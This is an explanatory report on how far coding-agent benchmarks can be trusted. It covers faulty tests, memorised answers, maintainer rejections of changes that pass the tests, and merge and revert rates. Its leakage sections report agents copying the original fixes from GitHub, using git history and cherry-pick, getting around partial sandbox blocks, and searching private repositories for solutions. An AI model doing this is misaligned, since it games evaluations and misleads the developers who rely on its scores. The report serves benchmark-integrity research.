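Human review costs about $100 and takes an hour of labour per task, according to figures cited in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026), which tests whether AI can take over some of the work. Its answer key is the labels that human reviewers had given to tasks from SWE-bench and Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark in seven other programming languages. The study kept only tasks on which all the reviewers agreed.

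Two researchers removed 148 of the 981 labels on SWE-bench's tests, mainly because reviewers had wrongly approved tests that required an exact error message missing from the description. Among the 833 that remained, 39% of the tasks had inadequate tests, compared with 26% in the other seven languages. Because the team dropped every task on which reviewers disagreed, these percentages don't show how common the problem is in the full benchmarks.

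Unclear descriptions were much rarer, at about 5% of the agreed cases in both groups. In Python, the tasks with inadequate tests had gold patches averaging 78 lines, compared with 14 for the others. This fits the suspicion that larger changes leave more room for mismatches, but in the other languages the tasks with inadequate tests had slightly smaller patches.

The team then asked several AI systems to find the tasks with inadequate tests, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, an earlier auditing tool called SPICE, and the team's own system, ExLabel. ExLabel studies tasks that people have already labelled, writes notes about its mistakes, and looks up the relevant notes when it judges a new task. The table gives the results on 165 Python tasks, with each system running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The counts are calculated from the study's published rates.

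| System | Inadequate tests found (of 56) | Adequate tests wrongly flagged (of 109) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 | 5 |
| Codex | 17 | 5 |
| SPICE | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 52 | 23 |

The coding agents missed most of the faulty tests although they could explore the whole repository. In django-15869, the description asks the developer to retire a feature called `length_is`, but the hidden test passes only if the code gives a warning in exact words that the description doesn't include. Codex and Claude Code found that Django's other tests also check the exact wording of such warnings, and concluded that this one was fair. But an agent can't work out the required words just from knowing that Django checks them.

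ExLabel's result is promising, but its makers also built and cleaned the answer key, and the system did much worse outside Python. With the same model, it found 37 of the 62 tasks with inadequate tests in the other languages and wrongly flagged 86 tasks with adequate tests.

OpenAI's audit of Pro used AI under more favourable conditions. Its agents could run the tests and study other models' failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. The agent-assisted review still labelled 49 fewer tasks broken than the engineers did. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories of fault that the agents reported. The largest difference was over weak tests, which were the engineers' most common choice of fault for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) in the agent-assisted review.

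OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted review undercounted faults. The engineers may also have been too quick to find faults, because every task they saw had already failed the automated filter. They judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis, but they could revise their judgment afterwards. Including some tasks that the filter had passed, without telling the engineers which, would have shown how often they called a sound task broken.

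## Have the models already seen the answers?

Most of the software work that a benchmark builder can collect is public, and AI companies train their models on public code. Aleithan and colleagues found that 94% of SWE-bench's tasks predate the training cutoffs (the dates when the training data ends) of the GPT models they tested. A model may therefore have seen a task's answer in the same public records that make the task realistic.

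An answer can leak in three ways. Suppose an agent has to fix the recipe program's half-egg bug. The model's training data may have included the volunteer's fix. The cook may have written in her report that the program should divide with `/` instead of `//`, which in Python rounds down to a whole number. Or the agent may find the volunteer's pull request while it is working. A company that kept the recipe program out of its training data would prevent only the first leak.

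### Answers in the training data

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 received each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to elicit details it had not revealed itself. It could change its questions, rewrite the other model's instructions and supply the first words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the tested model had revealed. When the evidence that a model had already seen the task looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

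All three models reproduced parts of fixes or task descriptions, though OpenAI's published examples aren't equally convincing. Given only the ID django-11099 and a request for the task's text and patch, Gemini wrote out both changed lines of the username fix with the right file and line numbers, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the patch. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of django-11451 and recited the two added lines, including the check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. But it put the lines before the step that looks for an identifier under another name, such as `email`, so its patch would reject any login that supplied the address under that name. Opus quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package. The fix deleted those lines, so Opus could have learned them from an old copy of Astropy without seeing the fix.

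OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of tasks that produced strong evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar experiment in which people revealed each task description piece by piece and checked whether a model mentioned details it had not yet seen. For each model they tested, more than 65% of the tasks in Verified showed clear signs of a leak. For more than 18%, the model recalled part of the patch or tests. The second figure is stronger evidence because the first can include cases where a model only named an affected file, which it can sometimes work out from the issue.

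A model that can recite a fix when asked won't necessarily use it when solving the task. The 31 almost impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 passed are better evidence that memory affects scores. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had "maybe" added this option "around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, so a model can benefit from a leak without having seen the benchmark or the patch.

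The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The best score on Verified had risen by only 6.0 points in the six months before the audit. The total effect of memory could be smaller or larger than 6.2 points, because some of the 31 passes may have been lucky guesses and memory may also have helped with tasks whose tests are fair.

### Naming the faulty file

A model that has to read the code to find a bug should struggle without it. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) tested this in *The SWE-Bench Illusion* by giving ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the text of an issue. Each model had to name a file that needed changing, and its answer counted as correct only if the full path matched a file in the gold patch.

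OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 76% on Verified. That could reflect general knowledge of well-known Python projects, so the researchers also tested the models on other SWE-bench tasks, newer issues from the same projects, and issues from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. They repeated the analysis after removing issues that mentioned file paths or import statements. The table gives o3's results from the paper's charts, but the paper's text gives somewhat different ranges for the last two groups.

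| Source of the issues | Number of issues | o3 named a correct file | Without issues that mention paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76% | 70% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 200 | 69% | 63% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 217 | 59% | 50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 55% | 47% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised specific SWE-bench tasks and are biased towards the benchmark's projects. The first conclusion has better support, because all ten models did worse on newer issues from the same projects. But on the full sets, six of the ten did at least as well on the seven projects outside SWE-bench as on those newer issues, which is hard to reconcile with a strong bias towards SWE-bench's projects.

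Even the drop on newer issues has other possible causes. OpenAI screened Verified for clear descriptions, which should make the right file easier to guess. Most of the newer issues date from after the original benchmark, but some may be older than the models. If the models had seen those too, the comparison would understate the effect of memory.

The researchers also deleted the functions that each gold patch had changed and asked models to write them again. The models saw the issue, the rest of the file and the functions' names. To separate memory of the fix from memory of the old code, the researchers calculated

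Δ = overlap(model's code, fixed code) − overlap(model's code, old code)

Overlap is the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appear in the version being compared (a token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of one). On Verified, the Claude models' code was closer to the fixed version, so Δ was positive. On the newer issues, Δ was negative for all but two of the models tested. The models received the issue in both cases, so this pattern suggests that they had memorized some of the older fixes.

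### Answers in the issue

Aleithan and colleagues also checked GPT-4's 251 passing patches against the original issues and their discussions. In 82 cases (32.67%), they judged that the issue or its comments clearly stated the solution. One SymPy issue contained the exact code that fixed it.

A third of one agent's successes, 82 cases, were on tasks that contained their solutions. Those cases are 3.6% of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, although some of the tasks that the agent failed may also have contained solutions. If the 82 did not count as successes, the agent's pass rate would fall from 10.9% to 7.4%.

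The 32.67% figure also counts solutions that appeared only in comments. Epoch AI explains that a model running SWE-bench Verified gets the title and body of the issue, along with the old code. It doesn't get the comments, so the figure probably overstates how often this kind of leak affects a standard run.

When the issue contains the solution, the task is still real work. A maintainer told in a bug report which operator to replace would check the suggestion and use it. An agent that does the same has done the job, but its score is weak evidence of whether it could have found the cause of the bug. Benchmark designers could score such tasks separately instead of deleting them.

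### Answers found during the run

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source projects. In several runs, the agent found the original developer's pull request on GitHub. METR excluded those runs, then read every other run on the same issues and excluded a few more.

An agent may be able to find the answer even without the internet, because Git can restore a project's old files while keeping the later changes in its history. In a test run by Cursor, a coding tool company, its Composer 2.5 model found the commit that fixed a bug, read it, and used `git cherry-pick` to copy the fix into the old code. Jain describes this run in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, which also reports how common such lookups were.

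Cursor had another AI agent examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its maximum effort setting, on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing agent saw what Opus did but not whether the attempt passed. It concluded that Opus had found the merged pull request or corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word in 57% of the attempts, and had searched the later project history in 9%. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

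Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score on Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. In July 2026, OpenAI gave 80.3% as the best result on those tasks, which is between Opus's two scores.

Opus passed about 637 tasks with access and retrieved the fix in about 400 (63%) of them, but it passed only about 100 fewer when Cursor cut off access. Even if all the lost passes were on tasks where it had retrieved the fix, it could still solve about three quarters of those tasks without doing so. Some of those solutions may have come from its training data, which sealing off the environment doesn't remove.

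These lookups also changed how models ranked. The table shows four of the results that Cursor reported on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | With history and internet | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Composer ranks second of the four with access and last without it. Cursor sells Composer, so it had little reason to exaggerate that result, although Jain also uses the findings to argue for private tests like Cursor's own. He cautions that the size of the gaps depends on the prompts, and that agents tried to look up answers more often when told to work without stopping.

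*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, also describes agents using both the project history and the network to find fixes. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding-model developer Poolside, shows that an agent may try one route when a tester has blocked only the other. Poolside had already cleaned up the local project when an agent tried to download Django's whole repository from GitHub and search its history for the relevant change.

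### Telling memory from skill

The usual check for memory is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Suppose memory adds m points to a model's score on the old tasks, and those tasks are also easier by d points. The gap between the two scores is then

s(old) − s(new) = m + d

A single comparison of scores on old and new issues can't separate the effect of memorization from that of difficulty. Aleithan and colleagues, for example, collected 548 issues newer than their models' training cutoffs. After discarding suspicious passes, they found that GPT-4 in SWE-agent resolved 3.97% of issues in the original benchmark and 0.55% in the new set. But the new set left out Django, which supplies 37% of the original, so the two sets may differ in difficulty as well as age.

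One way to estimate d is to test a second model whose training ended before either set existed. Suppose model A scores 60% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, while the second model, B, scores 45% and 35%. B's 10-point drop must come from difficulty. If the new tasks are harder for A by the same amount, memory explains the other 10 points of A's drop. This estimate can be wrong because harder tasks may not lower both models' scores equally.

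Chen, Yang and colleagues instead disguised the code. They reworded the issues, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered functions, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program changed the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the same tests could grade the result. After reordering or rewriting code, the team checked that the existing tests still passed and that the bug was still there.

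GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.3% on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the code lowered its Verified score to 35.6% but didn't change its score on the newer tasks. If the disguise works only by removing familiar details, about 11 points of the gap came from familiarity. The other 18 could come from the newer tasks being harder or from memorization that the disguise didn't block.

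The other three models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on Verified. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which lost the most, attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak. On the three models for which the team tested each change separately, new names lowered scores the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2 points, so paraphrasing alone does little to protect a public benchmark against leaked answers.

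New names can also make code harder to understand for someone who has never seen it. A reader can guess that "QuerySet" has something to do with databases, but would learn nothing like that from "LedgerSuite". The team answers this objection by pointing to the unchanged score on newer tasks, but the model passed only 19 of those 110 tasks. A drop proportional to the one on Verified would have been about four or five passes, which chance could easily hide. The experiment is good evidence that agents rely on familiar names, but weaker evidence that all of the drop comes from memory.

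Familiarity with the code made little difference to most models' scores in Rahman and colleagues' study of Python classes, but the models had no repository to search. Knowing where things are in a project may help an agent far more than it helps a model that only fills in missing code.

### What each defence costs

Fresh tasks are the most direct defence against answers in the training data. The benchmarks SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live keep adding recent issues, so testers can choose ones newer than the model. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that these collections are small and cover a limited range of issues. Someone also has to keep replacing the tasks, and a score on March's issues isn't directly comparable with a score on September's. The answer to a fresh task can still leak during the run, because the benchmark's builders need a finished fix to check the tests, and that fix may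 already be online.

SWE-Bench Pro relies on copyleft licences to discourage training on its code. When OpenAI checked Pro in early 2026, it found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The licences may not be the reason, since Pro was also newer and had longer patches. Licences also don't stop an agent from reading the public fix, as Opus did in most of Cursor's runs.

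Marker strings, often called canary strings, are unusual sequences of characters that a benchmark's builders put in its files. An AI company can then search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering of this kind, along with password protection for published benchmarks. Both help only if other people cooperate, since someone can repost a task without the string or share the unlocked files. Neither protects the original pull request, which was on GitHub before it became part of a benchmark.

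Sealing off the environment prevents lookups, but it also removes things that developers use, such as online documentation and the project history that shows when a bug appeared. CAIS and Cursor both replace the history with a single commit. Superconductor, another company that tests coding agents, instead keeps the history up to the point where the task begins and deletes later changes. This is more realistic, but Superconductor has to find every remaining copy of those changes. CAIS blocks a list of GitHub addresses and warns that stronger models may find ways around its fixes.

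Private code keeps answers out of public training data, but an agent that can log in to the company's private repository can still look them up. Superconductor built its tests from its own pull requests and found 12 runs in its logs where agents used GitHub's command-line tool to search for the original solution. Ten were by Grok 4.5 agents and two by Composer 2.5 agents.

Tasks written specifically for a benchmark, such as those in DeepSWE, start out with no public solution to memorise or look up, but writing them takes a lot of expert work. OpenAI calls private authoring "resource-intensive" but increasingly necessary. Once the builders publish the tasks and reference solutions, both can enter training data. Even if a model has never seen a task, it may know the surrounding project well, which could give it an advantage over a developer who is new to the code.

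Keeping the tasks private makes mistakes in them harder to find. Outsiders could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of Pro because they could read the tasks, but they can't read Pro's private ones. Anyone who runs a private test on a commercial model also has to send the issue and code to the company that operates the model, and trust that company not to train on them.

Even Scale AI's comparison of public and private tasks requires readers to trust the company. If a model does much better on the public tasks, those tasks could just be easier, and only Scale AI can inspect both sets to find out.

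## Is work that passes the tests good enough to use?

An agent could fix the half-egg bug by copying the recipe program's scaling function, correcting the copy and leaving the old one in place. Halving an egg would then give 0.5, and the hidden tests would pass. A maintainer might still send the change back, because anyone who later changed how scaling works would have to edit both functions. She might also want a new test, a line in the documentation, and code formatted like the rest of the project. Hidden tests rarely check any of this. To find out how much this matters, researchers have asked experienced developers to review agents' changes and followed agents' pull requests in real projects.

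### Eighteen issues and no mergeable change

For its August 2025 study, METR took 15 issues from stdlib-js, a very large JavaScript library, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The original developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. One issue asked for a function that cuts text by its visible characters. A computer may store a family emoji as several joined characters, and the function must not split them. The issue gave the function's name and inputs and linked to related code. The developer's 26 tests used ten kinds of input.

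Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working in a simple harness, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand, each for a different issue, and found that none could be merged without further work, including the four that had passed the tests. The table shows how common each kind of fault was.

| Fault | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
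|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts without adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these faults. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a change ready to merge, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The original developers had needed only three times as long to do the whole job. These estimates are rough, and the second is based on four changes. METR's staff also made the estimates by comparing the agent's code with the finished human version, which a developer doing the job for the first time would not have.

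The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written every change. Both projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on tests and documentation, so a team with looser rules might have accepted some of the changes. METR thinks instructions written for each project, with good examples, could have closed part of the gap.

### Maintainers judge 296 changes

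In March 2026, METR published a larger study with real maintainers. It recruited two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 of the original human fixes. Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change.

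METR put each change in a private copy of the project on GitHub, where the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, as they would at work. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks because the code was too old. METR also asked them not to penalise missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the agents, because all four of the changes that had passed in the August study had inadequate tests.

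The human fixes showed how strict the maintainers were. They accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had already merged every one. METR therefore corrected each model's result for this strictness:

corrected rate = share of changes accepted / 0.68

A model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its changes, and 100% if they accept its changes as often as they accept the human fixes. The test scores need no correction because all the human fixes pass the tests.

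The correction works well if maintainers turn down good changes at the same rate whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. Suppose a share q of a model's changes is as good as the human fixes, and maintainers accept the others with probability f. The share they accept overall is then

r = 0.68q + f(1 − q)

METR's correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted one bad change in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the changes were good enough, instead of 50%. The 68% acceptance rate for human fixes is also uncertain. It is based on 47 fixes, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the 68% too high and the models' corrected rates too low.

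After the correction, the models' test scores averaged 24.2 points higher than the rate at which maintainers accepted their changes (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, and none of the problems with the correction is likely to remove a gap of that size.

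METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review the 31 failed changes, and they approved one for only one of the 27 issues covered. OpenAI's audit found faults in a larger share of the benchmark's tasks, but METR's three projects did not include Django, the largest source of tasks. The assumption is probably safe for METR's sample but less safe for the whole benchmark.

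#### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some changes had bugs or did not fix the issue, even though they passed the hidden tests. Others fixed the issue but broke something else. The rest worked, but their code was wordy or did not follow the project's standards.

These reasons show progress that a single score would hide. Claude Opus 4 did much better on the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted barely more of its changes. On many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

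Test scores also seemed to rise faster than acceptance, which would mean the gap was growing, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The table shows how the results change with the choice of data, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data | Test score minus acceptance rate, in points | Test score's extra gain per year, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, corrected | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
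| All five models, uncorrected | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at their release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap is between 18 and 35 points in every row, but the yearly difference changes sign in scikit-learn, and when GPT-5 is left out, it is tiny compared with its error. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and METR calls the finding suggestive.

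Each agent in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again, so METR does not claim that agents are unable to write mergeable code. An agent told to follow the project's naming rules might have produced a good version a few minutes later. All the changes came from one harness, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025. The study is good evidence that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an agent resolves 60% of real issues, but it does not show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

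### Writing down what a maintainer wants

Having maintainers read every change is slow and must be repeated for each new model. Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, tries to record their judgment once and apply it automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 open-source projects they look after. The maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, including its rubric.

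In FrontierCode, the agent receives a short description of the job and the project's general rules on tests and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) contrasts them with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must rebuild part of a Python library for analysing networks so that it runs at least 5,000 times faster. That task's instructions list the features the agent can leave out and explain how the hidden checks will work. FrontierCode's agents have to work out more of this themselves, as a new contributor would.

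Some criteria in each rubric are blockers, meaning faults for which the maintainer would refuse the change. The others cover qualities such as readability and carry different weights. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and xᵢ is 1 when the change meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the scoring rule amounts to

score = 0 if the change fails any blocker; otherwise ∑ wᵢxᵢ / ∑ wᵢ

A change that clears every blocker but misses criteria worth a tenth of the total weight scores 90%, while failing a single blocker brings the score to 0 even if every other criterion is met. This scoring is closer to a merge decision than an ordinary average would be, because in an average tidy formatting could make up for a broken login. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker.

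Different methods check different criteria:

- Hidden tests check whether the change works, and ordinary commands check that the project still builds and follows its formatting rules.
- The grading program runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail.
- Limits on the files and number of lines that the agent may change catch unnecessary edits.
- A language model reads the change and judges qualities such as design and readability.

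On some complex tasks, another language model edits the hidden tests, or the application's code, to match the names and wording that the agent chose. Such edits could have let a correct pyreverse change pass even though it lacked a function called `get_annotation`. But editing tests to fit a solution might also hide a real fault.

One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent has to add a `LOG_WARNING()` function to a C++ project and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, but if someone later makes `LOG_WARNING()` write to a file, the first line will go there and the rest will stay on the screen. No test of the current behaviour could catch this, but a maintainer can. A less demanding project might have merged the change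 and fixed the problem when it came up.

#### Current scores

At launch in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Version 2.0, released on 27 October, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those of version 1.1. The table gives Cognition's results for both versions, with each model at its best effort setting.

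| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These eight models scored within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but their scores spanned 28 points on version 2.0. Their ranking also changed, with SWE-2 dropping from third place to sixth. No attempt can score more than 100%, so the pass rate must be at least as high as the average score. Opus 5.5 therefore cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts at version 2.0.

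Some of the new criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. A user may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists in another, as with Django's username check, and the agent is supposed to fix both.

#### Can the grading be trusted?

Lu and colleagues took several steps to make the rubrics reliable. Each task's author tried to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether the rubric would reject it. The author also had to write four solutions of varying quality so that reviewers could check whether the scores distinguished them. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

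There is little evidence that these steps worked. Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro. They describe this in one place as a lower rate of false acceptances and in another as fewer misclassifications, which would also include false rejections. They don't report how often the language model's verdicts match a maintainer's, which is the figure readers most need. Berndt and colleagues say researchers still have to establish how rubric scores relate to code quality. They left FrontierCode out of part of their analysis because its tasks are private.

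FrontierCode also has no human score for comparison, so a score of 45.5% could be close to what a good developer would get on a first attempt, or far below it. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition says its reviewers often found overlooked cases in the merged code. One of its automated checks found a security hole, which the company reported to the project. The rubrics may therefore be stricter than maintainers are in practice. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human fixes that their projects had merged, so some human work would presumably fail FrontierCode as well.

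Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. Its product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026), cites the model's score on "our proprietary benchmark". Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models run in several harnesses, including Devin, Claude Code and Codex, and that runs flagged for looking up solutions online score zero. Outsiders can't check whether the private rubrics are fair.

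### How many of agents' pull requests do projects merge?

METR's maintainers knew they would never have to look after the code they accepted. Maintainers of live projects do have to look after the code they merge, so their decisions are better evidence of whether the work was wanted. The AIDev dataset collects such decisions. According to Gorinova and colleagues, it contains 456,000 pull requests that coding agents opened in 61,000 repositories, and projects accepted between 35% and 64% of them, depending on the agent. By comparison, leading models were scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

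A pass rate covers every task the agent was assigned, but an acceptance rate covers only the pull requests that somebody opened, and a lot can happen before a pull request opens. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how much the benchmark exaggerates.

Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 60 right. If the product opens a pull request for every job and the project merges the 60 good ones, the acceptance rate is 60%. Another product might use the same agent but show the code to the user first. If the user discards 30 of the 40 bad attempts, it opens only 70 pull requests and the acceptance rate is 86%, even though the agent is no better at the work.

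Acceptance rates differ from benchmark pass rates in other ways too. Users choose which jobs to give an agent and may avoid those they expect it to fail. Most benchmarks grade the agent's first version, but maintainers can ask for changes, so the version they merge may be the agent's third attempt or include a person's edits. Maintainers also reject good code, for instance because someone else has already fixed the problem or the project doesn't want the feature. An agent's acceptance rate can be higher or lower than its pass rate, depending on which effect is strongest.

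*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a more recent analysis, shows how much the figure depends on the sample. It uses pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 in the part of AIDev that covers projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The merge rates in the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Median lines changed | Merged changes reverted within 90 days |
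|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 63 | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 495 | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 76 | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 52 | 11.5% |

Projects merged 71% of the agents' pull requests in this sample, close to the 76% for people. But Codex opened almost two thirds of the agents' pull requests, and the rate for the other agents was 51%. Projects don't merge all of people's pull requests either, so an acceptance rate of 100% is not a realistic target.

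Only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests have review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Those Copilot pull requests received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. Many Codex users may have been merging changes to their own projects after a quick look, in which case the 83% reflects how people used Codex more than the quality of its code.

### What happens to the code after the merge?

A project may discover only later that a merge was a mistake. For 90 days after each merge, Kraishan counted the commits to the file that the merged change had altered most, and searched their messages for signs of a revert, a commit that undoes an earlier one.

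Codex's changes were followed by a revert about half as often as people's, while Devin's were followed by one somewhat more often than people's. The differences between people and the other three agents could be due to chance. The agents' rates ranged from 6.1% to 14.5%, a wider gap than most of those between agents and people. Kraishan therefore argues that buyers and researchers should not treat AI-written code as a single category.

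The comparison with people has a weakness in its sampling. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 repositories that also contained agents' pull requests. Only 9,750 of the agents' 33,596 pull requests came from those repositories, yet the revert figure for Codex alone covers 17,756 merged changes. A large part of the Codex sample must therefore come from projects with no human changes in the comparison. If those projects were less active, or reverted code less often, Codex would look better for reasons unrelated to its code.

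The method can also miscount. It misses cases where a developer rewrites bad code without using a word like "revert". And because it searches all later commits to a file, it could count a revert of someone else's change to that file.

Another of Kraishan's measures shows how dividing by size can mislead. He defines churn as the number of follow-up commits F for every 100 lines that the original change altered:

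churn = 100 × F / C

Churn here is the number of later commits to a file per 100 changed lines, so a longer change has lower churn for the same number of commits. Claude Code had a median churn of 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people, but its typical change was also nearly ten times as long. Three later commits to a file would give a churn of 0.6 for a change of 495 lines and 5.8 for one of 52 lines. When Kraishan compared the raw numbers of follow-up commits, the difference between Claude Code and people was negligible.

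Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often signal a security problem, such as a password written directly into the program. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but longer changes have more lines where a pattern can appear. The search does not show whether an attacker could exploit any of these patterns.

Kraishan concludes that the extra maintenance work some people feared from AI-written code has not appeared on these measures. That is fair for the first 90 days in popular projects, but a duplicated function may cause no trouble until somebody changes one copy a year later. His results don't conflict with METR's, because METR's maintainers judged everything that passed the tests, while Kraishan could only follow code that had already been merged. If reviewers filter out the bad changes, the merged code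 can be as durable as human code even when much of what agents submit is not good enough. Reviewers would then have the extra work of catching the poor changes.

### Do agents save developers time?

The saving from an agent depends on how long the developer would have taken alone, and on everything the agent leaves for her to do:

time saved = T − (time to instruct and wait + time to review + time to repair)

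In METR's August 2025 study, jobs took an average of 78 minutes without the agent, and the estimated time to repair the agent's work was 42 minutes. The developer therefore saves time only if writing instructions, waiting and reading the code take less than 36 minutes in total. An agent that never produces a finished change can still be worth using, but the margin is small, and on a 20-minute job it may save no time.

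These estimates cannot show what happens when people use AI in their own way, but a randomised trial can. It randomly assigns work to be done with or without AI, so a difference in average time is unlikely to come from developers saving AI for the easy jobs. That selection is a problem in any study of pull requests that people chose to give to agents.

METR ran such a trial with experienced open-source developers in 2025, and the 18 issues in its August study came from two of the trial's projects. The developers worked more slowly when they used AI. METR writes that this surprised its researchers and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could resolve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without help. It finds the slowdown slightly less surprising now that maintainers have rejected so many changes that pass the tests.

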